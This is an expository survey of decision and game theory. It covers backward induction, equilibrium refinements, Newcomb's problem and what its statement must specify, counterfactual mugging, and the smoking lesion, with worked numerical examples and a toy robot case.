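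A single coherent example is enough to refute a claim about all cases, even if it is rather contrived. Stalnaker's is, since Bob takes Ann's continuing as a reason to doubt her, although backward induction recommends that she continue. In a note to *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, Stalnaker also objects to models in which whatever players believe must be true. Players in these models can't have false beliefs to revise, so the models can't describe Bob discovering that he was wrong about Ann.

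Halpern's condition is easier to accept when a different person makes each move. Suppose Carol makes the last move in the centipede game and receives Ann's payoffs. If Ann continues, Bob learns something about Ann, but he has no reason to change his mind about Carol, so he stops. *Epistemic foundation of the backward induction paradox* (Asheim, 2022) shows that when each player moves once, only backward induction survives its procedure for eliminating strategies, provided that beliefs about different opponents are independent and the payoffs have no relevant ties. When players move more than once, other outcomes can survive, because an opponent's past moves are evidence about her future ones.

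Bob could also revise his beliefs and still stop. Pacuit and Roy report that the dominant view now bases backward induction on *strong belief* in rationality, which a player keeps until something he observes contradicts it. If Ann continues, Bob can still believe she is rational, because she may have expected him to continue. A rational Ann would then stop at her second move, so he stops first. *Keep 'hoping' for rationality* (2009) allows a player to become rational after others have learned that she was not. Bob can then admit that Ann has just blundered and still expect her to choose rationally next time. Both rules support backward induction here, but each assumes more than that the players are rational and know it.

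### Which mistakes?

Economists who apply game theory usually rely on equilibrium concepts that settle, or at least constrain, what players believe after such a move. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is best given the strategies of the others, but a player can still plan to do something foolish at a point that play never reaches, because the plan doesn't affect his payoff. To rule out such plans, we need to know what he would believe at that point. Igal Milchtaich notes that Bayes' rule gives no answer, since the players would not have reached that point if they had followed their strategies. Evidential decision theory has the same problem with an act of probability zero.

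Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, solved this by supposing that players sometimes make mistakes, or "tremble", so that every possible move has a small positive probability. Play then has some chance of reaching every point in the game, so Bayes' rule applies everywhere. An equilibrium is *trembling-hand perfect* if it is the limit of equilibria of games with such mistakes, for at least one way of letting the mistakes shrink to zero.

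To see why the words "at least one" matter, suppose that Ann can stay out of Bob's market, enter it with a weak product, or enter it with a strong one. If she enters, Bob must decide, without knowing which product she has, whether to start a price war or accept her entry. The table gives Ann's payoff first.

| Ann's choice | Bob starts a price war | Bob accepts her |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
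| Enter with the weak product | 0, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Enter with the strong product | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

In one equilibrium, Ann stays out because Bob would start a war if she entered. Suppose she sometimes enters by mistake, three times as often with the weak product as with the strong one. If Bob sees her enter, he assigns probability 3/4 to the weak product. A war is then worth 0.75 to him and accepting her is worth 0.25, so he would start the war, and she is right to stay out. If her mistakes involve the strong product three times as often as the weak one, the two values are reversed, so he would accept her and she should enter with the strong product.

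Making all the mistakes a billion times rarer doesn't change the ratio between them, just as it didn't for the single agent who might two-box by a slip of the hand. Selten's test therefore allows both the equilibrium in which Ann stays out and the one in which she enters with the strong product and Bob accepts her. In the first equilibrium, Selten treats any entry by Ann as a slip rather than something she planned, so she could enter with the weak product even though it never pays her more than the strong one.

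*Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson 1982) makes players' beliefs an explicit part of the solution. As Bonanno (2010) explains, a solution in this sense consists of a strategy for each player and, for every point where someone might have to move, a set of probabilities for how the game has gone so far. Each player's strategy must be best given those probabilities. The probabilities must also be *consistent*, which means that they are the limit of what Bayes' rule would give if every move had a small positive chance. In the market game, consistency allows Bob any credence in the weak product if Ann was supposed to stay out.

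Consistent beliefs can also be hard to interpret. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, showed that a belief can be the limit of reasonable beliefs even though no single hypothesis about the players' strategies would produce it. Kreps and Wilson had claimed that a surprised player could always justify consistent beliefs by a single alternative hypothesis about how everyone was playing.

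*Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality* (2016) describes perfect and sequential equilibrium in terms of what the players know about each other. Perfect equilibrium requires common knowledge that the players are always rational, while sequential equilibrium requires only common knowledge that they are always rational to within an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than any ordinary fraction. So common knowledge of rationality can be compatible with several equilibria, and which one applies depends partly on the assumptions about prior probabilities.

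Jörn Rothe objects that equilibrium concepts of this kind assume that players still regard an opponent as rational after she deviates. Selten assumes that players' mistakes are independent. If Ann continues in the centipede game, Bob concludes that she did so by mistake, which is no evidence about her second move. He expects her to stop there, so he stops.

The result changes if one mistake is a sign of others. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ann is a habitual continuer, who never stops, and a 99% chance that she is rational. If Bob planned always to stop, a rational Ann would stop at once. Only a habitual continuer would let him reach his move, so he should continue when he gets there. If he planned always to continue, a rational Ann would continue as well, so he would have little reason to think she was a habitual continuer and should stop. In equilibrium, a rational Ann continues about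 2% of the time. When Bob reaches his move, the chance that Ann is a habitual continuer is then one in three, and he continues with probability 1/3.

As the chance of a habitual continuer shrinks to zero, so does a rational Ann's chance of continuing, but Bob still continues with probability 1/3. In the limit, this is the equilibrium that Binmore defends for the centipede game. Ann stops at once, as backward induction predicts, but continuing would be worth 1 + 3 × 1/3 = 2 to her, the same as stopping. Binmore concludes that stopping is not the only rational choice, and that perfect common knowledge of rationality need not differ sharply from a close approximation to it. Independent slips and rare habits lead to different plans for Bob, however unlikely both are made.

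Stalnaker quotes a textbook by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole, who write that events of probability zero are irrelevant in decision problems but important in games. He suspects that this difference comes only from how theorists have formulated decision theory and game theory. Transparent Newcomb supports his suspicion, because it has a single agent who needs a value for an act she gives probability zero.

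### Decisions based on beliefs nobody could have

A theorem about agreement raises a related problem. Aumann proved in 1976 that two people who start with the same probabilities can't have common knowledge that they now assign different probabilities to an event. Michael Bacharach extended this result from probabilities to decisions. Tarbush's *Agreeing on decisions* (2013) sets out Bacharach's theorem and a criticism of it by Moses and Nachum.

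Suppose that Carol and Dan are doctors deciding whether to operate on a patient. Carol has seen a blood test and Dan has seen a scan. It is common knowledge that Carol will operate and that Dan would not. Bacharach makes two assumptions. The doctors are *like-minded*, so they would make the same decision if they had the same information. They also follow a version of Savage's sure-thing principle: if you would make the same decision whichever of several things you learned, you make that decision when you know only that one of them is true. The proof then runs as follows:

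1. Carol would operate whether the blood test was positive or negative, so she would operate without knowing the result.
2. Dan would refuse whether the scan was clear or not, so he would refuse without knowing the result.
3. Without their results, Carol and Dan have the same information, so they must make the same decision, which contradicts steps 1 and 2.

Moses and Nachum object that Carol has seen the blood test in every state of Bacharach's model, so she always knows whether it is positive or negative. The proof nevertheless depends on what she would decide if she didn't know. Like-mindedness also requires her to have a decision for the case in which she has seen only Dan's scan, which never occurs in the model. In general, Bacharach's theorem requires decisions based on beliefs that the agent has in no state of the model.

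Tarbush repairs the model by adding counterfactual states. For each way each agent could know less, he adds a copy of every original state. In one set of copies, Carol doesn't know the blood result, while Dan's information is unchanged and he still believes she knows it. The sure-thing principle now concerns a belief Carol has somewhere in the model. Tarbush also weakens like-mindedness, so that Carol no longer needs a decision for the case in which she has seen only the scan. With these changes, he proves that Carol and Dan must agree in the copies, and therefore in the original states.

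In the added states, though, Carol oddly believes that she knows whether the blood test was positive, without believing either that it was positive or that it was negative. This is because the only states she considers possible there are original ones, and she knows the result in all of them. Tarbush accepts that agents in these states can fail to notice their own ignorance and leaves open whether another construction could avoid this.

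Dov Samet instead gives the missing belief to someone else, such as a trainee who has seen neither result. He assumes that if you know someone is better informed than you are, and you know what she will do, you do the same. A trainee who knew that Carol would operate and Dan would refuse would therefore have to do both, which is impossible, so the two doctors can't disagree. This avoids imagining that Carol has forgotten her own test, but it requires an actual person who knows less than everyone else.

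Tarbush doubts that his method would carry over easily to backward induction. His added states describe only agents who know less than they actually do. But in the centipede game, Bob needs a belief for the case where he learns something about Ann that contradicts what he thought he knew.

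## What must be stated before Newcomb's problem has an answer?

The rules of the centipede game don't specify Bob's beliefs about Ann, and whether he should stop or continue depends on them. Critics make a similar complaint about the opaque version of Newcomb's problem, even though both of its acts are possible. Some say the usual wording leaves out facts the answer depends on, and others say no situation could match that wording.

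In Nozick's description, the predictor has often predicted your choices, never wrongly as far as you know, and has often been right about people like you who faced the same boxes. But to apply EDT, you need to know how often she is right about people who take one box and, separately, about people who take both. According to Neal, Levi's *Newcomb's Many Problems* (1975) takes high accuracy to mean only that she is usually right overall. That doesn't determine those two figures, so Levi concluded that the problem has no determinate solution.

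Two predictors can be equally accurate overall but differ in how well they identify one-boxers. Suppose 1,000 people play and 990 of them take both boxes. A predictor that forecasts two-boxing for everyone is right 990 times, but wrong about all ten one-boxers. A predictor that identifies all ten one-boxers but mistakes ten two-boxers for one-boxers is also right 990 times.

| Predictor | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for both boxes |
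|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0% | 100% | $0 | $1,000 |
| Careful | 100% | 99% | $1,000,000 | about $11,100 |

EDT recommends taking both boxes from the careless predictor and one box from the careful one. In general, if r₁ is a predictor's accuracy for one-boxers and r₂ is its accuracy for two-boxers, EDT recommends one-boxing when r₁ + r₂ is greater than 1.001. When the two accuracies are equal, each must be greater than 0.5005, which is the familiar threshold.

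Neal quotes Robert Stalnaker's recollection that he was not puzzled when he first heard of a predictor who was right 90% of the time. He assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes, so she could predict that for everybody. This would give her an excellent record if almost everyone did take both boxes, but many people would not. An encyclopedia article, *Newcomb's problem*, reports a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 39.0% chose both boxes and 31.2% chose one.

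This gap is easy to fill by stipulating, as Neal does, that the predictor is equally accurate for both choices. EDT doesn't require equal accuracies, but our intuitions might depend on them. If the predictor is right about 20% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, EDT values one-boxing at $200,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. Neal wonders whether self-described evidential decision theorists would really leave the $1,000 behind if they thought the other box was 80% likely to be empty.

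A record of success also doesn't explain why the predictor succeeds. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, argue for one-boxing, but agree that you should take both boxes if she has merely been lucky. They require her success to be lawlike, so that she would also have been right in cases that didn't arise. If she succeeds by secretly emptying the large box when someone reaches for both, causal theorists should take one box too, because their choice affects what that box contains.

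J. L. Mackie, as quoted by Neal, says in *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation* (1977) that no conceivable situation satisfies everything a reader would naturally take the story to specify. Maitzen and Wilson argue in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that the circumstances that supposedly define the problem lead to an infinite regress, so nobody has managed to set it up, and they recommend taking neither side. Burgess defends the problem as legitimate against this charge and similar ones in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (2012).

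### Two games in one story

According to Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, the story describes two different games. Benford knew Newcomb, who said he would take only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a godlike being. Let y be your choice and g the prediction. There are two ways to write their joint probability:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) · P(y)

P(y, g) = P(y | g) · P(g)

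Wolpert and Benford give each equation to an imaginary player. Fearful uses the top one. He thinks the predictor controls P(g | y), the probability of each prediction given his choice, and that he controls only P(y), the probability of each choice. If she is perfect, he does best by making one-boxing certain, which brings him $1,000,000. Realist uses the bottom one. He thinks the predictor controls P(g), the probability of each prediction, and that he can give his choices any probabilities he likes, which will be the same whatever she predicted. He does best by making two-boxing certain, which brings him $1,000 more whatever she predicted.

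The two games are incompatible. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about each choice. Then she predicted one-boxing in 90% of the cases where the player takes one box and in 10% of the cases where the player takes both. But if Realist decides by tossing a coin independent of her prediction, the chance that she predicted one-boxing is the same however the coin lands, so it can't be both 90% and 10%. He avoids the contradiction only if he is certain to make one of the choices. The same argument works for any accuracy above one half, so Wolpert and Benford call the predictor's perfection a red herring. On their view, Fearful and Realist both maximise expected utility, and they disagree only because the wording leaves open which game they are playing.

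Neal replies that Realist's game leaves out the predictor's skill, which is the point of the problem. A two-boxer can accept that forecasts and choices are correlated. Perhaps your upbringing influences both, so they can match without either causing the other. Under CDT, you should still disregard the correlation, because your choice doesn't produce it. This seems right. Wolpert and Benford use only two variables, so their equations can't represent a common cause. Once we add one, there is a single game, and EDT and CDT still disagree about it.

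### What the participant must not know

José Luis Bermúdez doubted that anyone could describe a Newcomb problem completely. He challenged those who think the problem counts against evidential theories to describe one case fully and explain convincingly how a rational person could have the probabilities it requires. Neal responded in August 2026 with a list of thirteen conditions.

Some of the conditions that must be stated are about the players. They are human beings, and they must include people who take one box, people who take both, and people inclined to think carefully. The predictor is part of the physical world and examines the players without changing how they think. She fills the boxes before they deliberate, and her accuracy, R, is the same for both choices. The players then have plenty of time to deliberate and are free to change their minds. They know the rules and the value of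 R, care only about the money, and play once.

The decisive condition concerns everything else they know. Given what you choose, nothing you know should change how likely you think it is that the forecast was right. If B is all your knowledge, including your private thoughts while deliberating, then:

P(correct | one box and B) = P(correct | both boxes and B) = R

For EDT, the problem must state what you know about the predictor's forecast, because EDT uses all your evidence, not just her record with other people. If you know something that reveals her forecast, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, and EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both boxes.

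Neal gives an example in which the published accuracy is correct but this condition fails. Everyone decides at random. Half the participants take one box with probability 0.8, and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the groups apart but can't foresee how anyone's randomizing will turn out, so she predicts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and two-boxing for everyone in the 0.2 group. She is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

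| What you know | EDT's value for one box | EDT's value for both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Only that she is 80% accurate | $800,000 | $201,000 |
| That you are in the 0.8 group | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| That you are in the 0.2 group | $0 | $1,000 |

If you have decided to take one box with probability 0.8 and know how the predictor works, you can deduce that the large box is full. Her forecast is then certain to be right if you take one box and wrong if you take both. Before you randomize, you still think she is 80% likely to be right, since 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8. So you can't infer how accurate she is given each choice even from your own overall confidence in her, just as you can't infer it from the overall record in Levi's objection.

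Nozick excluded random choices in a note, stipulating that if you decide at random, the predictor leaves the large box empty. Neal finds this arbitrary, and compares it to emptying the box whenever someone uses logarithms while deliberating. The rule also requires a definition of randomizing. For example, you might take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. You can't predict the result until you work it out, but someone who already has the number can. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that if the predictor foresees that you will take one box with probability p, she should fill the large box with probability p. EDT then recommends p = 1 and CDT recommends p = 0, so the theories still disagree. But if you toss a fair coin, her forecasts of your choice are no better than guesses.

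The decisive condition can also fail when nobody randomizes. Viger and colleagues describe a game show where an oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99% of the time, interviews two contestants. One, a single parent of three, takes one box and wins $1,000,000. The other is a graduate student in philosophy whose friends have been scoffing at that choice. Cassandra asks her only whether she is a philosophy student, and she then takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

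Neal points out that the student in this story, which is meant to embarrass two-boxers, could have worked out what was in the large box before she chose. She knew that philosophy students nearly always take both boxes and that Cassandra knew nothing else about her. From this she could infer that the large box was empty. For her the boxes might as well have been transparent, so EDT also recommends taking both.

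Neal tries to repair the story by making the student a former military intelligence officer who has just started the course and doesn't know what philosophy students do. Her own choice might then be evidence of what they usually do, and so of what Cassandra predicted. But she may also think that her background makes her unlike the others. Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without being any good at predicting former intelligence officers. So the student must know little enough about philosophy students for her choice to be informative, and must also think she is typical of them.

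### A predictor who could exist

Neal answers Bermúdez by describing a predictor who sorts people into categories and uses statistics on how people in each category choose. In one example, 80% of people are in a category where 5% take one box, and the other 20% are in a category where 55% do. If the predictor predicts the more common choice in each category, she is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. She can make the two rates equal, at about 77%, by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

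She can't get these statistics by asking people what they would do, because their answers might not match their behaviour when real money is at stake. Neal instead has her run fake sessions, in which she tells people that she is accurate to degree R and perhaps bribes others to confirm it. If the choices she observes don't allow that accuracy, she tries again with a lower R until she can achieve the accuracy she claims. Later participants can then believe the claim because of her real record.

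She also has to keep participants from knowing both their own category and how often she predicts one-boxing for it. A participant who knows both can calculate the chance that the box is full without considering what they will choose. She could prevent this by using categories based on traits few people know about themselves, such as brain volume or which variants of a gene they carry, rather than height or birthplace.

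Private knowledge is harder to control. In one of Neal's calculations, the predictor is right 70% of the time, and you know you belong to a minority of 20% of participants. If you began with no idea how any group chooses, you should think it only about 56% likely that the predictor is right about you. For the other 80%, the figure is about 73%. Strictly speaking, the decisive condition fails, but EDT still recommends one-boxing because 56% is well above the threshold. A problem can therefore fall short of Neal's exact specification without changing what either theory recommends.

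The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky ran something close to this in 1992. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices from several dozen earlier answers. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 or nothing. They also told participants that 92% of people who took only the second box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both. Of the 40 participants, 65% took only the second box. But the program didn't exist, the stakes were about a dollar, and people had little time to think, so Neal doesn't count it as a real Newcomb problem. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, though they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

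Neal argues that you should take both boxes from a predictor who uses categories, and supports this with a simpler game in which she makes one forecast for everybody. She fills every participant's large box if most people in the population take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. You know only that the proportion of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and you think these equally likely. If you take one box and regard yourself as typical, the probability that one-boxers are the majority is:

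(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if you take both, it is 80% likely that two-boxers are the majority. The decisive condition holds, so EDT recommends one-boxing. But the boxes are all full or all empty, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the common taunt that two-boxers should explain why they aren't rich doesn't apply here.

This game suggests that EDT can mislead you even in a fully specified problem, but a one-boxer can reject the comparison. In the standard problem, one-boxers and two-boxers play on the same day, and most one-boxers leave richer. Neal therefore also uses an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which a gene explains why choices and forecasts match. Suppose you could pay $500 to find out which variant you have. Pollock says you would take both boxes whatever the result, so you should save your money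 and take both now. Arif Ahmed answers that your choice is evidence about the box before you learn the result but not afterwards, so you face a different problem once you know. He says that assuming this difference can't matter begs the question against EDT. Neal's conditions give each theory a definite answer, but they don't determine which theory is correct.

### When the forecast is nearly perfect

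According to Neal, a predictor can't be right 99.99% of the time just by sorting people into categories. Someone's choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind, or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee such things, the predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and the room in detail. Neal doubts that this is possible for every participant, since quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person's physical state and small errors might change the choice.

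People who made up their minds years ago would know their own commitments. If they also knew how the predictor worked, they could deduce her forecast, as the philosophy student could have, so interviewing them instead would not work as well.

Neal's argument that you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation also conflicts with the condition that you know the setup. If we enforce that condition, there is no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor. If we relax it, we also have to say what you would want if you were the simulation. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be real or simulated, and you want the real participant to have the money either way. Taking one box instead of two then loses $1,000 if you are real and gains $1,000,000 if you are simulated, so CDT favors it by an expected $499,500. If you wouldn't care about the real participant if you were the simulation,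 CDT recommends taking both boxes as usual.

The number of simulations matters too. Suppose she runs three, each of which can randomize independently, and goes by the majority. You then do best by taking both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. If one simulation takes both boxes, the other two usually take one, so you occasionally collect the extra $1,000 at little risk to the million. The expected gain over always taking one box is only eight cents, but it means that "she simulates you" is still not a complete description of the problem.

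### Does your decision theory affect the forecast?

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers call one theory better than another without saying how they measure "better". Sjölander measures a theory by the average payoff people in a population would get if a policymaker made them all follow it.

To apply it, Sjölander writes Newcomb's problem as a set of equations, each giving the causes of one variable. Background factors such as age and education influence which decision theory a person follows, what she believes, and what the predictor forecasts. Her theory, her beliefs and her background determine her act. Let A be 1 if she takes both boxes and 0 if she takes one, and let Y be 1 if the predictor forecasts two-boxing and 0 otherwise. With x for the small sum and z for the large one, her payoff is:

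U = xA + z(1 − Y)

The act has no influence on the forecast, because it comes later. But the person's decision theory might have an influence, and the comparison depends on how much. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise if everyone followed CDT instead of EDT. Assume that people have correct beliefs about their population, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Followers of CDT then collect x more from the small box but lose zΔ on average from the large one, so CDT does better if:

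Δ < x / z

With the usual amounts, x / z is 0.001. Suppose the predictor forecasts two-boxing 51% of the time when everyone follows CDT and 49% of the time when everyone follows EDT. Followers of CDT then average $491,000 and followers of EDT average $510,000, so even this slight influence on the forecasts is enough for EDT to win. But if the predictor bases her forecasts only on age, sex and schooling, and the policymaker changes people's decision theories without changing any of these, her forecasts stay the same. Δ is then zero, and followers of CDT average $1,000 more.

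We can't tell from the predictor's accuracy which of these cases we are in. She might be 90% accurate because schooling influences how people decide, or because she can see the decision theory they follow at work in their eye movements or brain activity. EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the statistical link between acts and forecasts is stronger than x / z, but making everyone follow EDT pays only if the causal effect of the theory on the forecast is stronger than x / z. The usual statement of the problem specifies the statistical link but not the causal effect.

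Sjölander also proposes a "personal" decision theory, which tells each agent to maximise the benefit she expects the act to bring her in particular, rather than its average effect in the population. Like CDT, it recommends two-boxing, and the two theories do equally well if the predictor treats all theories that recommend the same act alike. This is a further assumption, because the predictor might find one theory's followers harder to predict than the other's.

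A theory that tells people to randomize can do better than any of these. Suppose it has them take both boxes with probability p, and let q(p) be the resulting probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing. If the best p lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies:

dq / dp = x / z

Neal's three simulations are an example of this. A majority of them take both boxes with probability q = 3p² − 2p³, so the equation becomes 6p(1 − p) = 0.001. The smaller solution is about 1/6,000, which Neal found by a different method.

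A causal theorist can accept all of this and still take both boxes. If Δ is large, a policymaker has a reason to make people into one-boxers before the predictor examines them, but it doesn't follow that someone standing in front of the boxes has a reason to leave the $1,000. Sjölander's equations give an exact answer to the policymaker's question, but whether that is the right question to ask about a decision theory is still disputed.

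### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, anyone who would pay the predictor $100 if a coin lands tails gets $10,000 if it lands heads. *Decision Theory is multifaceted*, a forum post, argues that the usual wording of this problem also doesn't say from what point you should judge your options. If the decision tree begins with the toss, paying is the better policy. But if you're told that the coin has already landed tails, it isn't obvious why the heads branch should count.

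If you should choose what would have been best "from the start", we need to know when the start was. It might be when you settled on a policy, your first conscious moment, or the beginning of the universe. Someone who judges from the beginning of the universe may have to treat other facts about the world as outcomes of a coin toss too.

In the comments, the post's author contrasts two wordings. The first gives the rules for heads and for tails, then asks what you do. That seems to ask for a policy, and the author thinks the answer is to pay. The second states that the coin has come up tails and asks what you do now, which makes refusing look reasonable.

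The author and a commenter also discuss a variant in which the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. People who always pay are certain to get $9,900, and people who always refuse get nothing. The author suggested refusing on the actual result while being someone who would have paid on the other, to get the full $10,000. The commenter objected that this works only if the coin lands the right way. Someone who plans to refuse on heads and pay on tails gets $10,000 on heads but loses $100 on tails, for an average of $4,950. Someone who refuses because she has seen the result would refuse on either result, so she gets nothing.

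*Decision Theory is multifaceted* also says that we may need to know how the prediction works. Suppose a predictor must write down whether you will choose the letter M or N, then hand you the paper before you choose. If you always choose the letter that isn't on it, she can't be right. The same commenter pointed out that she can still know what you would do after reading each letter. But she can't write a forecast that remains true once you have read it, so the problem has to specify whether you see the forecast before you choose.

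## When do an agent's beliefs fit the problem it is placed in?

Statistics can become false once people act on them, just as a forecast can become false once you read it. This happens to the statistics in the smoking lesion problem. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 80% of those with it smoke, compared with 20% of those without it. At the earlier death rates of 99% with the lesion and 1% without it, a smoker's chance of dying of lung cancer is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 79.4%, and a non-smoker's is 20.6%. Followers of EDT refrain from smoking because of this difference, while followers of CDT smoke anyway.

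Now give these figures to a population in which everyone follows the same theory.

| Population | Who smokes | Deaths among smokers | Deaths among non-smokers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the problem describes it | 80% with the lesion, 20% without | 79.4% | 20.6% |
| Everyone follows CDT | Everyone | 50% | No non-smokers |
| Everyone follows EDT | Nobody | No smokers | 50% |

In both populations, smoking is not correlated with the lesion and the figures are wrong. A follower of CDT who realises this could suppose, as Demski suggested, that the figures describe other people, but then she can't learn from them what her own choice is evidence of.

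In Sjölander's equations, the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT depends only on her theory and her beliefs. If the lesion changes neither, it can influence smoking only if some people follow neither theory. Suppose instead that half the population follows CDT and smokes, while the other half follows EDT and refrains. Smoking is then evidence of which theory someone follows, but not of whether they have the lesion.

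This result depends on Sjölander's definitions, in which both theories maximise the average utility of the population, so they give the same advice to someone who loves cigarettes and someone who hates them. If people consult their own tastes instead, the lesion can affect what they do. Suppose the lesion gives 80% of its carriers an urge to smoke, 20% of other people also have the urge, and everyone with the urge smokes. The original figures are then true, even if everyone follows CDT. But a person in this population can ask herself whether she has the urge.

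### Knowing your own urge

If she can tell that she has it, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. This is the *tickle defence* of EDT. The name comes from a version of Newcomb's problem in which you feel a tickle in your little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once you have checked your finger, your choice gives you no further evidence about the box.

Ellery Eells argued that a rational agent always has something like this tickle, because she knows her own beliefs and desires. Khan (2023) sets out the argument in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*. Let C be the lesion, A the act of smoking, and T a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, which Eells's critics and followers call a *metatickle*.

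1. The lesion can influence a rational person's act only through her beliefs and desires, so P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not C).
2. She knows what she believes and wants, so P(T) = 1. It follows that P(A | C) = P(A | not C).
3. Independence runs both ways, so P(C | A) = P(C | not A).
4. Smoking was evidence of cancer only because it was evidence of the lesion, so P(cancer | A and T) = P(cancer | T).

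In the population above, a woman who feels the urge should think it 80% likely that she has the lesion and 79.4% likely that she will die of cancer. Those numbers stay the same whether or not she smokes, so EDT now recommends smoking. This requires that a few people with the urge refrain for some unrelated reason, such as the price, because otherwise EDT could not assign a value to refraining. Fallenstein had a similar reason for being uncomfortable with using the smoking lesion against EDT. An AI system would know its own utility function, and therefore whether it valued smoking.

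Step 1 excludes a lesion that changes how people reason. Eells thought a rational agent would expect her training and general make-up to overwhelm any such influence. A commenter on *The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* says that if the lesion affects your reasoning, the question is ill-defined, because you may be unable to carry out some of the strategies you are comparing. Sjölander's result does not settle this case, in which some people follow neither theory.

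Step 2 requires an agent who knows her own mind. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, objects that Eells never made clear where this knowledge comes from. It could concern the beliefs she starts with or the ones she reaches by deliberating. Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, thought the final ones mattered. Huttegger builds on a model by Brian Skyrms in which, as in Joyce's, the agent keeps adjusting her credences as she leans towards one act or the other. If her credences eventually account for all the evidence her leaning could provide, the act itself adds no evidence, and EDT agrees with CDT.

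In Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter how the agent updates her credences on this evidence, because two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever her credences are. Khan shows that it can matter in Death in Damascus, where which city is better depends on what Death has done. The agent's choice there depends on her credences about Death's location at the end of her deliberation, and hence on the path her deliberation took. EDT and CDT agree in that problem only under further assumptions, which Khan finds questionable.

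*The smoking lesion doesn't really distinguish EDT from CDT* accepts the tickle defence for smoking but doubts it for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor there foresees your act and not just your inclination. If the predictor relied on an inclination that you could notice in yourself, Neal's condition on what the participant knows would fail.

### Robots that don't know what they want

To put followers of EDT into a smoking lesion problem with true statistics, you have to hide their desires from them. Demski does this in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. A factory makes equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, the others value it at −1 because of the expense, and both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Each robot uses its own utilities to calculate what to do, but the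 part of it that holds beliefs has no access to them and can learn the robot's type only from what the robot does.

Suppose the robots follow EDT and occasionally act at random. If the two types smoked equally often, smoking would not be evidence of a robot's type, so smoke-lovers would want to smoke. If smoke-lovers always smoked and the others almost never did, smoking would be a sign of certain destruction, and smoke-lovers would refrain. A commenter calculated that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers would end up smoking about 1.5 times as often as the robots that smoke only at random. About 60% of the robots that smoke are then smoke-lovers, compared with 50% of those that don't. For a smoke-lover, smoking is worth 10 − 0.6 × 100 = −50 and refraining −0.5 × 100 = −50, so it has no reason to change how often it smokes.

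The statistics are now true of the robots that use them, and EDT still does badly. Under CDT, every smoke-lover would smoke and gain 10, and the hunter would act the same. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, but thinks people are partly ignorant of their own values too.

Another commenter replied that the same ignorance can mislead CDT. With changed payoffs, a smoke-lover gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, −90 from smoking if he isn't, and 0 from refraining. A smoke-lover that follows CDT and gives itself a 50% chance of being one values smoking at −40, so it refrains. But the hunter is certain to destroy it, so smoking would have brought it 10. The commenter blames the calculation, in which the robot considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover but values the result as a smoke-lover would.

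Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory Without Luminosity*, propose a rule that would prevent this. An agent should use her credences conditional on the beliefs, desires and options she actually has, even if she isn't sure what they are. In their example, Jane's credence in rain is one half, but she is only 50% confident that it is. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is not one half and costs her $1 if it is. By the ordinary expected utility calculation, she should accept, since 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.50, but she would lose $1 because her credence is in fact one half. Under their rule, she declines.

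If the robots adopt this rule, a smoke-lover calculates as if it were certain to be a smoke-lover, and therefore certain to be destroyed. Smoking is then worth −90 and refraining −100 in Demski's version, and 10 and 0 in the commenter's, so EDT and CDT both recommend smoking in either version. The disadvantage is that the agent acts on facts about itself that it may not believe. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that, to win a nickel, such an agent might bet its life that it is in the situation it is actually in, even though it expects to lose the bet and die.

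### A problem as a function

Most philosophers describe a decision problem by giving an agent's beliefs, values and available actions at one moment. Demski calls this a *decision-point* in *Coherent Care*, an essay from 27 February 2026. The smoking lesion is a good decision-point because the agent's beliefs obey the laws of probability. Explaining what is wrong with it requires comparing her beliefs with what would happen if agents like her faced the problem.

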